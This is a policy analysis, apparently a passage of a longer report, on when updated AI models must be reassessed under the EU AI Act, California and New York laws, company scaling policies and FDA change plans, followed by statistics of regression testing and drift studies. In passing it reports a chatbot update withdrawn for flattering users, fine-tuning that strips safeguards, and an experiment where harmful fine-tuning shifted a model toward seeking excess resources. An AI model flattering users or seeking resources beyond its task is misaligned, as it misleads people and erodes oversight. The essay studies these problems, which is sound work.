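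When officials did act against released models that summer, they used a different power, export controls. On June 12, the Commerce Department placed them on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which ended public access. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports Anthropic's objection that other deployed models already had the capability in question. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Export controls can take a model out of service, but they don't give testers regular time to examine an update before its release.

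### The unpublished August framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework by August 1 and presented it to selected companies three days later. It had still not published the text on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an unresolved question. Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

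According to those people, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) also reported that the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, log who used them and limit access by the developer's own employees. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three people, that the policy would not apply to open-weight models, the category that includes gpt-oss.

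Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to launch, rather than early checkpoints. This reduces the differences between the tested model and the released one, but it also leaves less time for repairs. A repair that involved retraining would make the released model differ from the tested one again. The accounts don't state whether a developer must release exactly the weights that officials examined.

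Nothing in these reports suggests that the framework covers later updates. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called it a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites sources who said in September that the definition of a covered model was still unsettled. One said the government was in effect telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. On that reading, the developer decides whether a retrained version counts as new.

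The White House argues in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the order will strengthen cybersecurity while keeping the United States ahead in AI. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, defends voluntary testing, arguing that the government doesn't need coercive power because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before deployment and has had access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since 2024. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights offers a more qualified defense in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, valuing the order mainly for creating a benchmark that any future mandatory system would need.

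Other critics doubt that the program is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the action against Fable and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 as evidence of a de facto preapproval system. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, reached the same conclusion. Their argument is strongest for new flagship models, because neither episode shows officials reviewing routine updates.

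An even wider group has objected to the secrecy. In September, more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to publish the framework and warned of a loss of public trust, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the text on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and pointed out that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the benchmark might need to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

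That distinction is sound, because publishing the test questions could help a developer train for them, but publishing the length of a review would not. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies also want to know early whether the framework covers a model they are developing. They can't reserve time for a federal review unless they know this.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess models independently. It concedes that this would take longer but considers the delay manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and qualified staff.

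De Mooy wants a fixed maximum length for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. She argues that the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when the review period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when the period ends. Fine-tuning and other post-training updates can change a model's capabilities while using little computing power, so a threshold based on the computing power used in training can miss them. She would therefore pair any threshold with a way to detect "material post-training changes".

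## When an updated model must be assessed again

Under De Mooy's phrase "material post-training changes", someone must still decide which changes are material. A newly pretrained model clearly needs an assessment, but the need is less clear when a developer retrains a model every ten weeks, edits its system prompt overnight or gives it a new tool. Lawmakers and AI companies have set different criteria. Some rules depend on the computing power used for a change, others on its effect on the model, and others on how much time has passed. US medical device regulators can also approve a planned change before the maker carries it out.

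### One model for its whole life

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

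Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after launch, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, treats this as a rule without exceptions for the original provider. By this definition, GPT-4o and its five updates were one model, and two products with different names or version numbers would also be one model if they came from the same pretraining run.

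Since the model stays the same after an update, the Commission concludes that the provider must assess its systemic risks throughout its life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The provider must also keep the technical documentation up to date. Without these continuing duties, updates could go unassessed, because a provider places a model on the market only once and duties tied to that moment would not apply again with each update.

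The Commission uses a compute test for outsiders. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when that happens, the guidelines compare two amounts of training compute:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

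Suppose training the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A hospital software company that fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP has used one six-thousandth as much, far below the one-third threshold of 2 × 10^25. If the original developer spent 3 × 10^25 FLOP on further training, half the original amount, the result would still count as the same model, because the threshold does not apply to the original developer. If the model carries systemic risk and an outside developer can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. A developer whose modification does reach it has duties limited to that modification.

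De Mooy's objection to compute thresholds applies here too. An outsider could remove a model's safeguards with a short round of training and stay well below the one-third compute threshold. However, the Commission calls that figure indicative and says each case must be judged individually.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August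 2, 2027 to comply. Because retraining does not create a new model, an older model appears to keep the later deadline however often its provider has updated it.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the main changes, none of which alters when a provider must reassess a general-purpose model. The law firm gives 2026 dates for the Commission's guidelines, but they are dated July 18, 2025. The Omnibus does affect updates to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The rules for most of these systems now apply from December 2, 2027, and they cover a system already in service only if its design changes significantly after that date. A large update to an old recruitment tool could therefore bring it under those rules for the first time.

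### What Measure 7.6 requires

The detailed EU rules on reassessment are in the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code.

Before launch, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification.

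One example of such grounds is a material change in the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (which include the tools and computing power available to it). The Code mentions further post-training, additional tools and more computing power when the model answers as possible causes. A developer could therefore trigger the measure without changing the weights, for instance by letting a model reason for much longer or run code on its own.

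A model may also need to be assessed again when the developer has changed nothing, because an old "safe" result can become unreliable. People may start using the model in a materially different way, a similar model may be involved in a serious incident, or researchers may find a better way to test for a danger.

The deadline for updating the report depends on the cause. A signatory that learns of a problem after the fact should update the report within a reasonable time. If it deliberately makes a material change that customers will receive, it must complete both the updated report and a full assessment before releasing the change, whether or not it announces the release.

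In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. Samwald and colleagues consider it appropriate to give evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. At that pace, one team could not have kept up with the changes to ChatGPT's default model in early 2026. If all those changes had been material, OpenAI would have needed to run overlapping evaluations or update the model less often.

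The Code reduces this burden by letting developers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. After a new round of training on medical questions, for example, a developer might need to run new biology tests but could still use its earlier analysis of cyberattacks. A rollback should need little new work because the developer has already assessed the version it is restoring.

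For smaller updates, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. Poor results can lead to a full assessment. But the Code does not define "material", so the developer first decides whether an update needs the full process, and the AI Office can challenge that decision only if it learns of the update.

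### The six-month report and its exceptions

Measure 7.6 also has a calendar rule. If a model is among a signatory's most capable models on the market, the signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, even if no single change has triggered one. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
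- The signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk that the signatory has identified.

The second exception spares developers from reporting on a model that a more capable one is about to overtake. But the older model may remain in use for a long time. GPT-6 Luna, which serves people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, may reach far more people than GPT-6 Astra. The Code does not settle whether such a model is "amongst" a company's most capable. If it isn't, its developer must still respond to material changes but has no six-month deadline.

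Under the third exception, the developer compares the model with a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The model's scores on light benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The exception also requires that the developer foresees no materially different way for harm to occur and knows of no difference in behavior or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

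Each updated report includes a changelog with a version number and a date. The changelog records how and why the report changed, not every change to the model. The company normally gives the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report without delay.

The public sees less, because signatories publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could follow Measure 7.6 without its users learning anything about an update. The measure also does not require the developer to keep the old version available to users.

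### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so updates can bring a model above 10^26 FLOP. The Act places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

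Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law limits to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer may publish the report at the moment of release, which would leave outsiders no time to examine it first.

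The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to explain, in a published safety framework, how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Two companies could make the same change, and only one might have to report it. Large developers must still comply with the frameworks they publish. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company that ignored its own clear criterion would be easier to sue than one that had written a vague criterion. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so they have neither a statutory definition nor a published criterion for the phrase.

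A definition is unlikely to come soon. The California Department of Technology reviews terms such as "frontier model" each year and can recommend updates, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general write rules about these definitions, but lawmakers removed that power.

California also requires reviews and reports on a fixed schedule. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, by default every three months. These summaries can cover models not yet released to customers, which a report tied to deployment would miss.

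New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul had signed the original act in December 2025. The amendments replaced much of it with text close to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

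New York will require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law does not cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models. As in California, a developer's framework must address when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", a phrase from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike California's law, New York's gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so that office may be able to clarify what counts as a substantial modification without waiting for the legislature.

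### What the companies have promised themselves

The first versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies on severe risks set numerical triggers for new evaluations, based on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for one at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a fourfold increase or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

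Later versions of these policies rely more on the developer's judgment of what a model can do. Companies revise the policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Policy | Release | Capability gain | Compute | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | Only with a significant capability gain | Discusses a significantly more capable model when it is deployed | No fixed multiple | Risk report every three to six months |
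| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Every frontier model planned for external deployment | Incremental updates with unexpectedly significant gains | No fixed multiple | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | First external deployment of a new frontier model | Later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No fixed multiple | No fixed interval |

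OpenAI's policy also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if an earlier report no longer reasonably applies after the change. The EU treats affordances similarly. More generally, the policy applies to an updated deployment if the model could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address.

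An outsider with the right records could check whether a numerical trigger had been met, but such triggers were poorly suited to cheap post-training. A capability trigger is more closely tied to the danger, but for small updates the developer has to test a model to find out whether it has gained enough capability to need testing. Running cheap automated tests on every checkpoint would solve this problem if the tests covered the relevant skill. Anthropic's change of approach makes its reports more regular, but a model that isn't significantly more capable may have been in use for months before a report discusses it.

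### Reporting on a schedule and reporting per release

Suppose a developer updates a model every three weeks, and each update adds 2 points to its score on a hacking test. The developer treats a gain of 5 points as material but compares each version only with the one just before it, so no update counts as material. After six months and eight updates, the score has risen by 16 points. A scheduled report that compares the current model with the one in the previous report would show the whole increase.

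The developer could catch the cumulative gain sooner by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment. The third update would then bring the total gain to 6 points and trigger a new assessment after nine weeks. Anthropic's earlier policy used this kind of baseline. Measure 7.6 also suggests it, because the measure concerns changes that might undermine the justification in the existing Model Report. The phrase "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" is less clear, since the "existing" model could be last month's version or the one that the developer last reported on.

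Scheduled assessments also catch dangers that arise without a new release. Users may discover a way around the safeguards, or another company may connect the model to powerful new tools. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories of the EU Code, the AI Office presented ways to assess a model's risks using data on how people use it after deployment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data accumulates between releases, so a fixed date for reviewing it is useful.

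Reporting on each release catches sudden changes. If an update gives a model a dangerous skill the day after a half-yearly report, the next report may be almost six months away, and the harm could occur in the first week. An assessment before release could prevent it. Scheduled reports can also miss versions that are released and withdrawn between reports. OpenAI withdrew its o4-mini snapshot after less than a week, and a half-yearly report that described only the current model would omit it.

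The rules would work best together, as they do in the EU Code. Even so, scheduled reports should list every version in service since the previous report, with dates. Otherwise a regulator could learn that a model had changed over six months but not which of eight updates had changed it.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is poorly suited to software that improves through repeated retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without new submissions, as long as it follows the plan.

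The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024, recommends a plan with three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, including the data for retraining, the tests, the scores the new version must reach, and how the maker will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes combined. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the maker can't release it under the plan.

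An early example is Caption Guidance, AI software that helps a medical professional position an ultrasound probe and capture usable images of the heart. The FDA authorized it on February 7, 2020, before Congress had written change control plans into law, and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of one. In its decision, the FDA required a protocol stating how large a change would have to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol also had to set out the measures, passing scores and methods for testing changes within its scope.

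The approach suits Caption Guidance because the software has a narrow purpose. Experts can judge whether an image of the heart is good enough for a diagnosis, and the maker can repeat that test after every retraining. There is no comparable single test for a general chatbot, and any list of tests agreed in advance would cover only a small part of its behavior.

A plan for a chatbot could still cover some kinds of update. The developer might obtain advance approval for routine safety filters, support for more languages or limited retraining on programming, each with its own tests. Any other change would go through an ordinary assessment. Unlike the "materially undermined" and "substantially modified" standards, a plan would have the developer and regulator debate which changes are minor before the update is finished and the developer has a commercial reason to call it minor. The regulator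 would also need enough staff to read the plans, and AI regulators lack the FDA's long experience of reviewing devices.

### One personality update under each rule

Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot that millions of people use, to make it warmer and more agreeable. The retraining takes a thousandth of the original compute, and the product keeps its name. Its scores on tests of biology, hacking and autonomous work stay within the margin of error. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for being too flattering was roughly this kind of change.

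| Rule | Does it require a new assessment or report before release? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | No, because the test covers only outside modifiers | Little |
| EU Measure 7.6 | Yes, if the new behavior materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | When a change in personality is material |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the modification is substantial | Whether behavior can count when capabilities are unchanged |
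| New York's RAISE Act | Not before January 1, 2027, then much as in California | Whether the new state office will clarify the phrase |
| Anthropic's policy | Probably not, though the next periodic report could cover it | How much such a report would discuss personality |
| OpenAI's policy | Probably not | Whether a behavior change could make an earlier report inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind's policy | Probably not, unless tests show a greater ability to manipulate people | Whether those tests would detect ordinary flattery |
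| FDA change control plan | It does not apply to a general chatbot; in a medical device, the answer depends on the plan | How an unlisted change in tone would affect safety |

Measure 7.6 is the broadest because it includes propensities. The Code's examples are tendencies to manipulate or deceive, to produce misinformation and to depart from human intent. An overly agreeable chatbot might do any of these, for example by endorsing a user's false belief about an illness. The Code also lists public mental health among the risks that signatories must consider, which strengthens the case for an assessment when a product has millions of users.

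The opposing argument is that the AI Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and flattery does not require an advanced model. The Code's category of harmful manipulation also concerns the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and a chatbot's flattery of everyone may not be strategic in this sense. A developer could reasonably conclude that a slightly warmer tone needs only light tests, but this would be hard to defend if trial users had begun to follow dangerous advice because the chatbot approved of it.

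Developers can more easily avoid deciding whether to reassess an updated model when they lack measurements. A developer that tests for hacking but not for flattery may have no "reasonable grounds" to believe that anything relevant has changed. The Code partly addresses this by requiring continuous monitoring after launch, but users would already have the new version by then.

It is unclear whether California law requires a report when a developer thoroughly changes a model's character but its scores stay the same. The law's purpose suggests that no report is needed, because large developers' assessments concern mass casualties and very large losses. The wording is less clear, because it refers to a substantially modified *version* of a model rather than a substantial increase in its risk. The answer will probably depend on the developer's own published criterion, unless the attorney general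 challenges it.

OpenAI's 2025 policy makes a new assessment less likely than the 2023 version did, because the company removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. But it still bases the reassessment of later versions on a gain in capability or performance, and the update in this example has produced no measured gain.

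Whether a medical chatbot must be assessed again after a change in tone depends on whether tone matters to the device's purpose. If the chatbot were part of an authorized device that advised patients about their medicines, greater agreeableness might make it less likely to correct a wrong dose. A plan that covered only medical accuracy would not authorize the change, and the maker would have to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety. A plan could also set a limit in advance, such as that the updated model must not endorse a larger share of patients' dangerous beliefs than before.

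EU signatories could do something similar without any new law. They already have to state in their Model Reports the conditions under which their safety case would fail. A developer could include a maximum score on a fixed test of flattery, and an update that exceeded it would trigger Measure 7.6 even if the results of every dangerous-capability test were unchanged.

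## Measuring what an update made worse

A limit on a model's flattery test score protects users only if the developer can tell a real increase from chance. Language models often answer the same question differently each time, so an unchanged model can get two different scores. A better average score can also hide damage, because the new version may still fail questions that the old one answered correctly.

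Developers look for such damage with regression tests, in which they give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare the results. These tests can show what got worse, whereas cheaper tests may show only that a service has changed. However, faulty updates have passed regression tests.

### Same prompts, both versions

The tester keeps the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools and everything else the same, except for the change being tested. Both versions then answer every prompt, preferably several times. A person or a program marks each answer as acceptable or not. An acceptable answer might be a correct sum, working code or a refusal to help with a crime. The tester then compares the versions prompt by prompt, which statisticians call a paired comparison.

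Researchers call an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Imagine a test of 1,000 prompts on which accuracy rises from 80% to 82%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The two-point gain is the difference between the 8% of items that changed from wrong to right and the 6% that changed from right to wrong. A release note could accurately report the gain and leave out the 60 new failures, which might all concern drug doses.

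Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides by all the items, which gives 6% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items that the old version got right, which gives 7.5%. A developer that publishes the rate should state which denominator it used.

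Some flips occur even when the model hasn't changed. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, twice with the same command and with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, set to zero. Even so, 1.3% of about 25,000 results flipped between right and wrong. When they changed the hardware or serving software, 2.4% to 2.8% flipped. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and tiny rounding differences can lead to a different word and then a different answer. At those rates, between 13 and 28 of the 140 flips in the table could be noise.

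To judge whether a new version is better or worse, Kübler and colleagues use a variant of McNemar's test. The test excludes the 860 items on which the versions agree. If the update had no effect on accuracy, each of the other 140 would be equally likely to have become better or worse. A split at least as uneven as 80 to 60 would then occur by chance about 11% of the time, so 1,000 prompts are not enough to establish that the new version is better, though they provide much stronger evidence that its answers have changed.

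The number of flips alone is not enough to tell whether an update did harm. Kübler and colleagues tested two ways of running Llama 3.1 8B with less precise numbers, a common way to save money. One flipped 8.7% of the results without measurably reducing accuracy. The other flipped 9.0% and reduced accuracy by 0.79 points, which their test clearly identified as a real loss.

### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

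Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two pairs of model versions by having each model answer 2,000 exam-style questions ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. Most questions showed no reliable change, but for over half of them the model's accuracy was at or near 0% or 100%. Among the rest, Llama improved on 34% and got worse on 28%, while Qwen improved on 47% and got worse on 39%. The losses were concentrated in physics for Llama and law for Qwen.

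Cacioli also checked what a tester would have found from one answer per question, choosing the most likely word at each step. This method missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. One reason is that it reduces a probability to a yes or no. If a model's chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly falls from 51% to 49%, its top choice may switch from right to wrong, in which case the tester records a negative flip. If the chance falls from 95% to 55%, the top choice stays right and the tester records no change.

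Asking each question more than once also makes the overall score more precise, though with diminishing returns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than a simple comparison can.

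### How many prompts a test needs

If a version passes a share p of n prompts, the variance of its score is p(1−p)/n. The difference between two independent scores has twice that variance. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real change of size d. For this, d must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error of the difference (the square root of its variance). Squaring 2.8 gives about 7.85, and doubling that gives about 16:

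n ≈ 16p(1−p)/d² for each version

To detect a fall from 80% to 77%, take p as the midpoint, 0.785:

16 × 0.785 × 0.215 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,000

Each version must therefore answer about 3,000 prompts. This assumes that the tester compares only the two averages.

A paired test can need fewer because most items are equally easy or hard for both versions, so those differences cancel out. If the update has little overall effect, the variance of the paired difference is roughly the share of items that flip, f, divided by n. The tester then needs:

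n ≈ 7.85f/d²

If 14% of items flip, as in the earlier example, the tester needs about 1,200 prompts instead of 3,000. The reduction shrinks as the versions' results become less alike. If the results were unrelated, about 34% of items would flip and the tester would again need nearly 3,000 prompts.

| Fall to detect | Prompts per version, unpaired | Prompts per version, paired, if 14% flip |
|---|---|---|
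| 80% to 75% | 1,100 | 440 |
| 80% to 77% | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 80% to 79% | 26,000 | 11,000 |

Experts can't mark 3,000 answers as quickly as software can. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, grading both versions' answers to 1,200 prompts takes 200 hours. With only 100 prompts, the same test would reliably detect only falls of about ten points or more. Expert probing is therefore better suited to finding new kinds of failure than to measuring small declines.

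The formulas also assume that the prompts are independent. Miller found that for one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage, the true standard error was about three times the simple estimate. A test with that problem is only as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

Testers can save work by dropping questions on which a model's result never changes across repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues had one model answer 12,032 questions ten times each and found 5,604 on which its result stayed the same. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test, and the remaining ones still accounted for 86% to 89% of the changes in results caused by two kinds of compression. This method suits small numerical changes to a model but is risky after retraining. If the old version refused a request for a weapon recipe every time, the method would drop that request, and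 testers would miss a serious regression if the new version sometimes complied.

A large test can also miss a fault in a small area. If an update reduces accuracy on Portuguese medical questions by 20 points and those questions make up 2% of the test, the overall score falls by only 0.4 points. Testing each area separately would reveal the fault, but 20 separate tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce one false alarm on average. Kübler and colleagues therefore test both the pooled results and the worst-hit benchmark, adjusting the latter test for the number of benchmarks searched. A third test combines the evidence from all the benchmarks.

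### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of behavior drift, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The paper's first version, from July 2023, covered math problems, sensitive questions, code generation and visual puzzles. Its most widely quoted result was that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

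Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured behavior, not capability. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress what a model learned in pretraining, so a model can keep a skill but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt.

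Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the math test. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Both usually answered without doing the divisions needed to check.

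They had a similar objection to the code test, which checked only whether the output would run without editing. The June version added formatting marks around its code, and these alone were enough to make the output fail.

Chen and colleagues later revised the study and added composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 84% to 51%, a much smaller decline than the original one but still large. If half of the numbers were composite and the results on primes stayed the same, the March version must have got about 70% of the composites right and the June version nearly all of them. The June score is about what a model would get by answering "composite" every time, which is consistent with what Narayanan and Kapoor had found. The March version probably did better on composites than in their test because many of the new ones were easy, such as 16,450, an even number that the paper gives as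 an example.

The revision answers the objection about the test numbers, but its other results support the distinction between behavior and capability. In a new test, GPT-4 counted "happy numbers", which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average answer shrank from over 2,000 characters to 10. The June version had largely stopped writing out its reasoning. Without that request, accuracy rose from 27% to 32%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but after the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%.

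In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told *Scientific American* that it was very hard to say whether the models had improved or declined in general. Chen and colleagues attributed much of the drift to GPT-4 following instructions less closely. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that such a change could still break a customer's software. Reassessment rules that respond only to gains in capability would not cover a decline in instruction following.

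### Drift studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have measured how models behave as well as what they can do. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan points out that none of the outside studies of deployed models, including this one and the 2023 study, reports how small a change it could have detected.

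*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested chatbots daily in the weeks before the US midterm elections. Each chatbot also answered twice on the same day, to measure ordinary variation. For every model, answers from consecutive days differed more than answers from the same day, and for some models, answers 25 days apart differed almost as much as answers from competing models. But the chatbots could search the web, so news may have caused some of the drift.

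A model's behavior can change even under a pinned version name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August under an identifier that was supposed to stay fixed. One part of its bias had halved and another had not changed, so a single overall score might have missed the shift. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs but in all of the August runs, which suggests that the provider changed when the model reasons, not necessarily its weights.

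Kaplan's experiments show how much the reasoning setting can affect test results. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful, then asked the copies about unrelated behavior, such as whether they would decline resources beyond what a task needed. With reasoning turned on, a copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave the desired reply only 1.2 points less often than one trained on correct answers alone, a difference within the noise. With reasoning turned off, the gap was 30 points.

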